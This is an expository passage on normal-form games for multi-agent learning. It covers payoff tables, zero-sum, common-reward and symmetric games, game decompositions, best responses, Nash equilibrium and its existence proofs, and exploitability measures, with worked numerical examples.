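# Normal-form games for multi-agent learning: payoff tables, game classes, best responses and Nash equilibrium

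## Payoff tables and the classes of game they describe

A normal-form game models a situation in which two or more players each choose one option without first seeing the others' choices, and the combination of choices determines each player's payoff. It can be written as a table with one entry for each combination. Economists and biologists use these tables to study conflict and cooperation. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, need them because an agent's reward depends on what the others do. The best way to act is therefore undefined until the others' behaviour is specified, and a table is the simplest way to represent every case.

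John von Neumann proved the first major theorem on two-player games of pure conflict in 1928. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, date game theory to the book he published with the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. That book used the normal form and included a theory of games with any number of players, based on the coalitions they can form. The mathematician John Nash added an idea of equilibrium for players who act independently. He introduced it in the two-page *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) and developed it at length in *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951).

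### The parts of the table

A normal-form game consists of a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n, and, for each player i, a finite set of policies Sᵢ and a payoff function uᵢ. The payoff function assigns a number to every joint policy s = (s₁, …, sₙ), which lists one policy per player. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the same definition using the learning terms "agent", "action" and "reward". Game theorists say "pure strategy" for a policy, "strategy profile" for a joint policy and "utility" for a payoff.

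Much of the theory considers one player separately from the others. The symbol s₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all players except i, so (sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is the joint policy, and uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is player i's payoff for playing sᵢ when the others play s₋ᵢ.

With two players, the payoffs fit into two matrices of the same shape. Player 1 chooses row i and player 2 chooses column j, and their payoffs are A[i, j] and B[i, j] respectively. With more players, each matrix becomes an array with one dimension per player, and its size grows exponentially with the number of players. Ten players with two policies each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint policies and 10,240 payoffs.

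Four small games recur in this report. The first three are the standard examples that Albrecht and colleagues use. In each cell, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

**Rock-Paper-Scissors.** The winner takes 1 from the loser.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 (draw) | −1, 1 (Paper wins) | 1, −1 (Rock wins) |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 (Paper wins) | 0, 0 (draw) | −1, 1 (Scissors wins) |
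| **Scissors** | −1, 1 (Rock wins) | 1, −1 (Scissors wins) | 0, 0 (draw) |

In the **Prisoner's Dilemma**, police question two suspects separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent, or defect by testifying. Each suspect's payoff is minus the number of years they spend in prison.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −5 | −3, −3 |

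In the prisoner's dilemma, each suspect does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, defecting yields 0 instead of −1, and if the other defects, it yields −3 instead of −5. Yet when both defect, each gets −3, which is worse than the −1 each would get if both stayed silent.

**Coordination game.** Both players get 10 if they choose alike and nothing otherwise.

| | A | B |
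|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

**Bach or Stravinsky.** Two friends want to go to a concert together, but the row player prefers Bach and the column player Stravinsky.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

### Mixed policies and expected payoff

A player may also choose a policy at random. A mixed policy is a probability distribution over a player's policies, and a single policy is the special case that puts probability 1 on one row or column. Reinforcement-learning texts often call the distribution itself the policy, as Albrecht and colleagues do.

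The players draw independently, so the probability of a joint policy is the product of the probabilities that the players give to its parts. If σᵢ is player i's mixed policy, the expected payoff of player i is

uᵢ(σ₁, …, σₙ) = Σₛ σ₁(s₁) · σ₂(s₂) · … · σₙ(sₙ) · uᵢ(s),

with the sum running over all joint policies s. For two players, write the row player's probabilities as a column vector x and the column player's as y. The expected payoffs are then xᵀAy for the row player and xᵀBy for the column player, where ᵀ marks the transpose.

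Take Bach or Stravinsky, with the row player choosing Bach with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.5. They meet at the Bach concert with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and at the Stravinsky concert with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In the other half of cases they miss each other and get nothing. So

xᵀAy = 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.3,
xᵀBy = 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2.

We can also compute the expected payoff one row at a time. Against this column player, Bach earns the row player 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 on average and Stravinsky earns 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. These two numbers are the entries of Ay, and their average, weighted by the row player's mixture, is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.3. The expected payoff is therefore linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x. Nash built the definition on this property, for any number of players, and most algorithms for solving games use it.

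The friends in this game can expect higher payoffs if they coordinate their choices than if they randomize independently. If each tosses their own fair coin, they meet at each concert with probability 0.25, and each has an expected payoff of 1.25. If they both obey the same coin, they always meet, and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. No pair of mixed policies can produce this joint distribution, because it is not a product of the players' separate distributions. The players need a signal they can both see.

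### A row can be a single move or a whole trained agent

The definition doesn't limit what a policy can be. In Rock-Paper-Scissors a row is one gesture, but in work on trained agents it is often a neural network that has learned to play chess or StarCraft, and "playing row 3" means sending agent 3 into the match. In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) call such a table a meta-game, in which the players choose agents from a population and the agents then choose the moves.

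The entries come from matches between agents. If agent 1 wins 70% of its matches against agent 2, counting a draw as half a win, the table of win rates has 0.7 in row 1, column 2, and 0.3 in row 2, column 1, which add up to 1. Hernandez and colleagues subtract ½ from every entry, so these two become 0.2 and −0.2, which sum to 0. An agent's entry against itself becomes ½ − ½ = 0.

Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of work with tables of this kind, which they call empirical games. They stress that the table is only a model of the underlying game. It includes only the agents chosen for it, estimates their payoffs from noisy simulations, and represents each agent's long, reactive behaviour as a single choice.

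### What a one-shot table leaves out

A payoff table does not represent time, what each player knows at each point, or a state of the world that changes as the players act. More general models add these features. In a repeated game, the players play the same table over many rounds, and a policy may depend on the history so far. For example, tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma copies the opponent's last move. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, adds a state that changes with the players' actions and with chance, and each state has its own payoff table. If the players observe the state only partially, the model is a partially observable stochastic game. Albrecht and colleagues arrange these models in a hierarchy, with the normal-form game as the building block of the rest. Extensive-form games, which are trees in which the players move in turn, fall somewhat outside this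 hierarchy.

One can still write a sequential game as a table, provided that each policy is a complete plan for every situation that might arise. Suppose that the column player in Bach or Stravinsky first sees where the row player has gone. The column player then has four plans:

| | Always Bach | Follow | Avoid | Always Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

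The table includes all the payoffs, but only the column names show the order of the moves. The conversion is also wasteful, since a player with k situations to plan for and m moves in each has mᵏ plans, so ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 columns. Many mixtures of plans also produce the same behavior. Tossing a coin between "Follow" and "Avoid" makes the column player go to each concert with probability ½ whatever the row player did, and so does tossing a coin between the two "Always" plans. Nash encountered this duplication in a simplified three-player poker game, where he replaced the normal form with a description of each player by the probability of each act in each situation.

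Game theory usually assumes that the players know the whole payoff table. Learning agents typically start without knowing even their own payoff function and see only the reward from each joint action played, so an agent may be in a zero-sum game without knowing it.

### Zero-sum, common-reward, symmetric and general-sum games

The standard classes of game are conditions on the payoffs. For two players they are short equations between A and B:

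- In a **zero-sum game** the payoffs cancel in every cell: B = −A. One matrix is then enough to describe the game.
- In a **common-reward game** both players always get the same: A = B. Other names are team game and identical-interest game.
- In a **symmetric game** both players have the same policies, and a payoff depends on what a player plays and what it meets, regardless of which seat the player has: B = Aᵀ.
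- In a **general-sum game** no relation between A and B has to hold.

In a constant-sum game, the payoffs in every cell add up to the same number. Subtracting that number from one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum. The usual example is a game whose payoffs are raw win rates, which add up to 1.

The conditions are not alternatives, as the four examples show.

| Game | Zero-sum (B = −A) | Common-reward (A = B) | Symmetric (B = Aᵀ) |
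|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | yes | no | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | no | no | yes |
| Coordination game | no | yes | yes |
| Bach or Stravinsky | no | no | no, as labelled |

Zero-sum and common-reward exclude each other almost completely, since B = −A and B = A together force every payoff to be 0. Symmetry can join either. A common-reward game is symmetric exactly when A = Aᵀ. A game that is both symmetric and zero-sum has B = Aᵀ and B = −A, hence

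A = −Aᵀ, or entry by entry, A[i, j] = −A[j, i].

Mathematicians call such a matrix antisymmetric. On the diagonal, A[i, i] = −A[i, i], so a policy that plays against itself gets 0. With m policies, only the m(m − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal are free, so Rock-Paper-Scissors has three free entries. The shifted win rates in the previous example also form an antisymmetric matrix, which is why results about these matrices matter for ranking trained agents.

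"General-sum" has two meanings in the literature. Albrecht and colleagues use it for all games, including zero-sum games, while Hernandez and colleagues use it only for games that are not zero-sum. A convergence theorem for general-sum games therefore covers Rock-Paper-Scissors, a zero-sum game, under the first meaning, but may fail there under the second. This report uses the first meaning, which is more convenient for stating theorems because an algorithm that works for general-sum games then works for every game.

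The "no" for Bach or Stravinsky in the last column deserves a second look. Wellman and colleagues use the game as their example of an asymmetric one, and with the labels Bach and Stravinsky it is. But rename each player's options by taste:

| | Own favourite | Friend's favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **Own favourite** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Friend's favourite** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Now B = Aᵀ holds, though the situation is the same as before. Renaming the options of a symmetric game can also make it fail this test, which Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, gives as a reason to distrust definitions that depend on labels. Designers of learning systems choose the labels. For example, a chess program that always turns the board to the side of the player to move has relabelled the game so that one network can play both colours.

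Some games that seem fair are not symmetric under any labelling of the actions. In Matching Pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 from the column player if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If this zero-sum game were symmetric under some labelling, its matrix would have zeros on the diagonal, but it contains only 1 and −1. Renaming heads and tails does not make the players' roles the same, because one still wins when the coins match and the other when they differ.

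Nash had a wider notion of symmetry that covers this case. It allows any reshuffling of all the players' policies that maps each player's policies onto those of a single player and preserves the payoffs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, describe such a symmetry for Matching Pennies. It maps the row player's heads to the column player's heads, the column player's heads to the row player's tails, the row player's tails to the column player's tails, and the column player's tails back to the row player's heads. This swaps the two players, also swaps heads and tails for one of them, and preserves every payoff. They reserve the term "totally symmetric" for the narrower condition B = Aᵀ, which is what "symmetric game" ordinarily means in multi-agent learning. Checking the narrow condition takes one pass over the table. Finding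 all the symmetries in the wide sense is much harder, and Tewolde and colleagues prove it equivalent in difficulty to finding the symmetries of a graph.

### Splitting a game into a common part and a competitive part

Most two-player games are neither zero-sum nor common-reward, but each is a sum of one of either kind. Define

C = (A + B)/2 and Z = (A − B)/2.

Then A = C + Z and B = C − Z. The pair (C, C) is a common-reward game and the pair (Z, −Z) is a zero-sum game. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits Kalai and Kalai with observing that this split is unique, and *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (2010) proves it in one line. The difference between any two splits of the same game is a common-reward game (v, v) and a zero-sum game (u, −u) that sum to zero. Then v + u = 0 and v − u = 0, so u and v are both zero and the two splits are the same.

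For the Prisoner's Dilemma the split looks like this:

| Row, column | Payoffs | Common part C | Row player's zero-sum part Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, Cooperate | −1, −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cooperate, Defect | −5, 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Defect, Cooperate | 0, −5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, Defect | −3, −3 | −3 | 0 |

The last two columns show the dilemma. Against a cooperator, switching to defection lowers the common part by 1.5 and raises the defector's share by 2.5, a net gain of 1. Against a defector, it lowers the common part by 0.5 and again raises the share by 2.5, a net gain of 2. Defection lowers the common part in both cases, but the defector takes enough from the other player to come out ahead. In Bach or Stravinsky, C is much larger relative to Z. C is 2.5 in both cells where the friends meet, while the only nonzero entries of Z are 0.5 and −0.5.

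Kalai and Kalai used the split to define the "coco" (cooperative-competitive) value of a player's position. Let a be the largest entry of C and z the average payoff that the row player can guarantee in the zero-sum part. The row player's value is a + z and the column player's is a − z. In Bach or Stravinsky, a is 2.5 and z is 0, because the row player can guarantee at least 0 by choosing Bach and the column player can prevent anything more by choosing Stravinsky. Each friend's position is therefore worth 2.5. They can both get this amount if they go to the same concert and the one who gets their favourite pays the other 0.5. Chen, Richley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, extend the idea to learning in stochastic games. Splitting the game into two parts is not enough when there are more than two players,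 so they set each coalition against everyone outside it in a two-player zero-sum game and combine the results. These methods assume that players can pay each other, but an ordinary payoff table does not include such payments.

The split has a more serious weakness: it reacts to changes that make no difference to anyone's choice. Add 5 to the row player's payoff whenever the column player defects, and 5 to the column player's whenever the row player defects. Neither player can influence the bonus they receive, so each still gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become this:

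| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game is now a common-reward game with no zero-sum part, and mutual defection is the best outcome for both players. The players' welfare has changed but their incentives have not, so whether A = B holds depends on both welfare and incentives.

*Flows and Decompositions of Games* objects to the split on these grounds and favours another that first removes the "nonstrategic" part, meaning payoffs that a player's own choice cannot affect. It also uses a class that the matrix equations do not cover, called potential games. In a potential game, there is a single function of the joint policy such that, whenever one player switches alone, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The table just above is such a function for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is therefore a potential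 game.

A zero-sum game can also be a potential game. In the paper's example, the row player's payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first row and −1 and 0 in the second. Multiplying these payoffs by 2.5 and taking defection as the first option gives the zero-sum part of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Such games become rare as tables grow. The zero-sum games with h policies per player form a space of h² dimensions, and those that are also potential games form a subspace of 2h − 1 dimensions. That is 3 of 4 dimensions for h = 2, but 199 of 10,000 for h = 100.

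*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (2016) splits every game into four components: a common-interest game, a zero-sum game, a game equivalent to both a common-interest game and a zero-sum game, and a nonstrategic remainder.

Removing the inert payoffs also helps in the study of learning. *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (2020) analyzes a three-by-three game whose zero-sum part is a Rock-Paper-Scissors pattern with stakes of 8. The game's common part looks irregular, but subtracting a matrix whose entries are each a row term plus a column term leaves the same pattern with stakes of 2. The paper's function for testing whether learning is chaotic then equals 1 − (¼)² = 15/16 of its value for the zero-sum part alone, so the zero-sum part determines how learners behave in this game.

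### Classes of game for more than two players

The definitions of zero-sum and common-reward games stay the same with more than two players. The payoffs in every cell add up to zero in the first case and are all equal in the second. But with three players, being zero-sum implies far less about conflict. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has a single policy and receives minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. The first two players still face the same choices as before. Both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the coordination game can be turned into three-player zero-sum games in this way.

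Symmetry can mean several things. Wellman and colleagues call a game *anonymous* if all players have the same policies available and each player's payoff depends only on its own policy and on how many of the others play each policy. They call it *symmetric* if all players also have the same payoff function. For example, if drivers choose between two roads and the delay on each road depends only on the number of cars on it, the game is anonymous, but it is not symmetric if one driver minds delay more than the others.

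Both properties shrink the table, because we only need to count how many players use each policy. Wellman and colleagues mention early studies of pricing and bidding with up to twenty players and three policies. A full table for twenty players and three policies has 3²⁰ joint policies, about 3.5 billion. If the game is symmetric, the table only has to cover the 231 ways to divide the players among the policies.

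Many situations are symmetric only within groups. A game is *role-symmetric* if its players divide into roles, such as buyers and sellers, so that players in the same role are interchangeable and payoffs depend only on how many players in each role choose each policy. Ten buyers and ten sellers with three policies each give 66 × 66 = 4,356 combinations of counts. Every game is trivially role-symmetric if each player has a separate role, and a symmetric game is the case where all players share one role.

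Ham calls the first of these properties weak anonymity and uses "anonymous" for a stronger one, in which a player's payoff stays the same even when that player trades policies with someone else. Ham also describes games that are fair but not symmetric in the sense above. In one, three players sit in a circle and each chooses a or b. If exactly one plays b, that player gets 4, the next player round the circle gets 3 and the remaining player gets 7. No seat is better than another, because rotating the players' choices round the circle rotates the payoffs in the same way. But the game isn't symmetric, because a player who chose a gets 3 or 7 depending on which of the other two played b.

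Some work also uses a wrong definition of symmetry, which Ham traces to a 1986 paper by the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. In the correct definition, players who change seats take both their policies and their payoffs with them, so if player 1 moves to seat 2, the player in seat 2 now plays what player 1 played and gets what player 1 got. The faulty formula moves the payoffs in one direction and the policies in the reverse direction. This makes no difference with two players, because a swap is its own reverse, but it does with three. Ham's counterexample is a symmetric three-player game in which a lone player of b gets 3 and the two players of a get 2 each, where the faulty formula would require 3 to equal 2. Ham proves that for three or more players, only symmetric games with a common reward satisfy the formula, so a program that tests payoff tables with it will reject all other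 symmetric games with that many players.

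## Best responses, Nash equilibrium and how far a joint policy is from it

A player who knows how the others will play has an ordinary optimization problem. Any policy that solves it, pure or mixed, is a best response. Several policies can be equally good, so game theorists define best responses as a set:

BRᵢ(σ₋ᵢ) = {σᵢ : uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) for every mixed policy σᵢ′ of player i}.

In Bach or Stravinsky, suppose the column player chooses Bach with probability q. The row player's expected payoff is then 3q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky. Bach is the only best response if q is above 2/5, and Stravinsky is the only one if q is below 2/5. At exactly 2/5, both actions and every mixture of them have an expected payoff of 6/5, so every policy of the row player is a best response.

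### Why some pure policy is always a best response

A player's expected payoff from a mixture is a weighted average of the payoffs from their pure policies, so it cannot exceed the highest of those payoffs. Some pure policy is therefore always a best response. In a two-player table, the row player can find one by computing Ay and picking the row with the largest entry, without searching through the infinitely many mixtures.

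If a mixed best response included a policy that earned less than the highest payoff, the player could gain by moving that policy's probability to a better one. So every policy that a mixed best response uses with positive probability earns the same payoff, and no unused policy earns more. This is the indifference condition. Conversely, any mixture of policies that tie for the highest payoff is a best response.

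Take an opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three rows earn

- Rock: −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1,
- Paper: 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3,
- Scissors: −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2.

Paper is the only best response. Against an opponent who plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, every row has an expected payoff of 0, so every strategy is a best response, including always playing Rock.

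A best response is best only against particular opponents. Always playing Paper is the best response to the opponent above, but it loses every round to a player who always plays Scissors.

### Nash equilibrium

A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if every player's policy is a best response to the policies of the others. Equivalently, no player can gain by switching alone:

uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and every pure policy s of that player.

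It is enough to compare with pure policies, because no mixture can do better than the best of them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the only best response to anything the other suspect might do, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no equilibrium in pure policies, because in each of its nine cells at least one player could do better by switching. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly at random. Albrecht and colleagues point out that the coordination game has three equilibria. Both players can choose A, both can choose B, or each can choose between A and B with equal probability. Each player's expected reward is 10 in the first two equilibria and 5 in the third.

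### Why every finite game has an equilibrium

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and policies has at least one equilibrium if the players may use mixed policies. His 1951 proof uses a map that moves each player's mixture toward policies that would have done better. For a joint policy σ, let gᵢ(s) be the amount by which pure policy s would improve on player i's current payoff, or 0 if it would not improve on it:

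gᵢ(s) = max(0, uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)).

The map adds these gains to the probabilities and rescales the result so that it sums to 1:

σᵢ′(s) = (σᵢ(s) + gᵢ(s)) / (1 + Σₜ gᵢ(t)).

Suppose that both players of Rock-Paper-Scissors choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Each player's expected payoff is 0, and Paper is the only action that would earn more, with an expected payoff of 0.3. Adding this gain of 0.3 to Paper's probability and dividing all three values by their new sum gives the new mixture (0.5, 0.6, 0.2)/1.3, or about (0.38, 0.46, 0.15).

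The map is continuous and sends the set of joint mixed policies into itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from such a set to itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

A point that the map leaves unmoved is an equilibrium. At least one of the policies a player uses earns no more than the player's average. Its gain is therefore 0, and the map divides its probability by 1 + Σₜ gᵢ(t). If this leaves the probability unchanged, the gains must sum to 0, so no policy improves on what the player already gets. The same holds for every other player.

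The 1950 proof applies a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which extends Brouwer's to maps whose values are sets, directly to the best-response sets. These sets are never empty, and a mixture of two best responses is again a best response. If a sequence of opponents' policies converges and the best responses to them also converge, the limit of the responses is a best response to the limit of the policies. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees a joint policy in which each player's policy is a best response to the others' policies.

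Neither proof gives a practical way to find an equilibrium. Repeating Nash's map may not lead to a fixed point, and how much computation it takes to find an equilibrium in a general game is a separate problem. The theorem also assumes that the game is finite, and without that assumption an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins. Whatever mixture one player uses, the other can make their chance of winning as close to 1 as they like by naming a large enough number. In an equilibrium, both players would therefore have to win with certainty, which is impossible.

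### The mixed equilibrium of Bach or Stravinsky

Bach or Stravinsky has two pure equilibria, one at each concert. The indifference condition yields a third. Let the row player choose Bach with probability p and the column player with probability q. If both players mix, each must earn the same from both concerts:

- The row player is indifferent if 3q = 2(1 − q), so q = 2/5.
- The column player is indifferent if 2p = 3(1 − p), so p = 3/5.

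The row player thus chooses Bach with probability 3/5 and the column player with probability 2/5. They meet at each concert with probability 6/25 and miss each other with probability 13/25. Each player's expected payoff is 6/5, which is less than the 2 that the worse-off player gets at either pure equilibrium.

Probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 also appear in the literature for this game, but they fit a common version with payoffs of 2 and 1 instead of 3 and 2. With the payoffs used here, a row player who chose Bach with probability 2/3 would give the column player 4/3 from Bach and only 1 from Stravinsky, so the column player would stop mixing.

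In the mixed equilibrium, each player's payoffs determine the other player's probabilities. If the row player's payoff at the Bach concert rises from 3 to 8, the row player still chooses Bach with probability 3/5, but the column player's probability falls from 2/5 to 1/5, because 8q = 2(1 − q) gives q = 1/5. The equilibrium is fragile because neither player has an incentive to keep to its exact probabilities. With the original payoffs, for example, the row player earns 6/5 from any mixture when the column player chooses Bach with probability 2/5. But if the row player's probability of choosing Bach rises above 3/5, the column player's only best response is Bach.

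The same method works for larger two-player tables. We guess which policies each player uses, then solve the linear equations that give each player's guessed policies equal expected payoffs. We then check that all probabilities are non-negative and that no unused policy has a higher expected payoff. If either check fails, we try another guess.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

An algorithm rarely stops exactly at an equilibrium. With more than two players it may be unable to, because, as Albrecht and colleagues note, the equilibrium probabilities can be irrational numbers, which a computer stores only approximately. Researchers therefore measure how much the players could still gain. Player i's deviation gain at a joint policy σ is

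δᵢ(σ) = maxₛ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ).

A player's gain from switching to a best response while the others keep their policies is never negative, and it is zero for every player exactly when the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues call this gain the player's regret. It differs from external regret, which compares a learner's past payoffs with those it would have received from the best single fixed policy.

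Three measures combine these gains:

- A joint policy is an **ε-Nash equilibrium** if no player's deviation gain exceeds ε.
- **NashConv** is the sum of all players' deviation gains.
- **Exploitability** is NashConv divided by the number of players.

In a two-player zero-sum game, NashConv has a simpler form. The row player's gain is max(Ay) − xᵀAy. The column player receives the negative of A's entries, so that player's gain is xᵀAy − min(Aᵀx). The term xᵀAy cancels when we add the two:

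NashConv = max(Ay) − min(Aᵀx).

This is the duality gap. In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) use it to measure how fast fictitious play, a classic learning rule, approaches equilibrium.

Suppose both players of Rock-Paper-Scissors again use (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The entries of Ay are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2, and those of Aᵀx are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2. The duality gap is the largest entry of Ay minus the smallest entry of Aᵀx, which is 0.3 − (−0.3) = 0.6. Each player earns 0 and could earn 0.3 by switching to Paper, so NashConv is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 and exploitability is half that, 0.3.

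The formulas also work outside zero-sum games. In the earlier Bach or Stravinsky example, the row player chose Bach with probability 0.6 and the column player with probability 0.5, and their expected payoffs were 1.3 and 1.2. The row player could earn 1.5 by always choosing Bach, a gain of 0.2. The column player earns 1.2 from either concert, so it cannot gain by deviating. NashConv is therefore 0.2 and exploitability is 0.1.

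Papers define "exploitability" differently. *Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian et al., 2025) adds up the players' best-response payoffs without subtracting their current payoffs or dividing by the number of players. Leaving out the subtraction makes no difference in the zero-sum games it studies, because the current payoffs add up to zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the formula would give −6 at mutual defection, where NashConv is 0. Wellman and colleagues measure a joint policy by the largest gain any player could make by deviating.

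The choice matters most when the players are not equally far from a best response. The table compares two joint policies in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In the second, the row player still uses (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) but the column player chooses uniformly. The row player then can't gain by changing policy, while the column player could gain 0.3.

| Measure | Both use (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Only the row player does |
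|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains (NashConv) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average gain (exploitability) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Largest gain | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An average can also hide one player who could gain a lot by changing strategy. If one of a hundred players could gain 10 and the rest nothing, exploitability is only 0.1. Exploitability also depends on the payoff scale, so scoring wins and losses as 1 and 0 gives half the exploitability of scoring them as 1 and −1. Values from different papers are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula and payoff scale.

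### Why a small gain need not mean a nearby equilibrium

*ApproxED* (2023), which presents two methods for games with continuous policies, calls exploitability the main measure of closeness to a Nash equilibrium. Exploitability measures only how much players could gain by each changing only their own policy. These gains are small near an equilibrium, because payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, but they can also be small at a joint policy far from every equilibrium.

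Albrecht and colleagues give a two-by-two example:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

At (B, D), the row player would lose 1 by switching and the column player would gain 1, so this is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1. The column player always does better with C than with D, and the row player's best response to C is A. The only equilibrium is therefore (A, C), where each player gets 100, compared with 1 at (B, D). If the 100 were a million, ε at (B, D) would still be 1.

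Something similar occurs in a game that Wellman and colleagues estimated by simulation. Three bidders compete for three goods in successive auctions, and each bids a fixed fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7) of what the next good would add to the value of its winnings. If all three bid 0.5, each earns 36.8. A bidder who switches alone to 0.3 earns 36.9, and one who switches alone to 0.7 earns 25.6. The deviation gain is only 0.1, yet the game's one equilibrium is for all three to bid 0.3, which earns each 51.5. The payoffs are averages over 10,000 runs, and if they are off by little more than 0.1, all three bidding 0.5 could also be an equilibrium.

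In two-player zero-sum games, a small gap guarantees that payoffs are close to their equilibrium values. The value of the game, which the minimax theorem defines, lies between min(Aᵀx) and max(Ay). If these differ by 0.01, the row player's mixture guarantees at least the value minus 0.01 against any opponent. The probabilities can still be far from those of any equilibrium. Suppose one row gives a payoff of 1 in every column and another gives 0.99. A player who always plays the second could gain only 0.01 by switching, but no equilibrium uses that row.

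### What the equilibrium condition leaves out

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching alone, but players may still gain by switching together. When both players toss coins in the coordination game, neither can gain alone, but both would double their payoff if they moved to A together. For the same reason, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as mutual defection is in the prisoner's dilemma. Both players would do better under mutual cooperation, but it is not an equilibrium because each would gain by defecting.

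The condition also applies only to what happens when everyone follows the joint policy. In the version of Bach or Stravinsky where the column player first sees the row player's choice, it is an equilibrium for the row player to choose Stravinsky and the column player to plan "Always Stravinsky". The row player would fall from 2 to 0 by switching to Bach, and the column player already gets the maximum of 3. But if the row player did choose Bach, the column player would get 2 by going there too and 0 by sticking to the plan. This flaw doesn't lower the column player's payoff as long as the row player never chooses Bach. Game theorists exclude such equilibria with a stricter condition, subgame perfection, which requires best responses after every possible sequence of moves and so cannot be checked from the payoff table alone.

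Nash equilibrium is a property of a joint policy, not of how players reach it. A joint policy can be an equilibrium even if no plausible learning rule leads to it, and when a game has several equilibria, the definition gives no reason to expect one over another.

### Checking a candidate

To check whether a pure joint policy is a Nash equilibrium, we need only its own cell and the cells that one player can reach by switching policy alone. With n players, there are Σᵢ(|Sᵢ| − 1) of these neighbouring cells, where |Sᵢ| is the number of policies available to player i. A game with ten players and two policies each has 1,024 cells, but a check takes only 11. If each cell takes thousands of simulated matches to estimate, an analyst can confirm an equilibrium without filling in the rest of the table. A single neighbouring cell in which the switching player does better shows that the joint policy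 is not an equilibrium.

Symmetry reduces the work further. In the auction game, each bidder earns 51.5 when all three use 0.3. A bidder who switches alone earns 44.2 at 0.5 and 28.9 at 0.7, so all three using 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium. Checking this requires only three of the ten situations that differ in how many bidders use each fraction.

Checking whether a mixed joint policy is an equilibrium takes more cells of the payoff table than checking a pure one. For two players, we compute Ay and Bᵀx and compare the largest entry of each with that player's current payoff. With more players, each expected payoff is an average over every combination of policies the others might draw. If each of ten players mixes two policies, the check needs all 1,024 cells.

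A check of this kind covers only the policies in the table, so a table of trained agents leaves out every agent that nobody has trained yet. The auction result rules out gains from 0.5 and 0.7 but not from other fractions or more sophisticated bidding rules. Wellman and colleagues also simulated a bidder at 0.4 against two at 0.3. That bidder earned 50.48, less than 51.5, so the equilibrium remains an equilibrium when 0.4 is added to the table.

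### When the best response has to be learned

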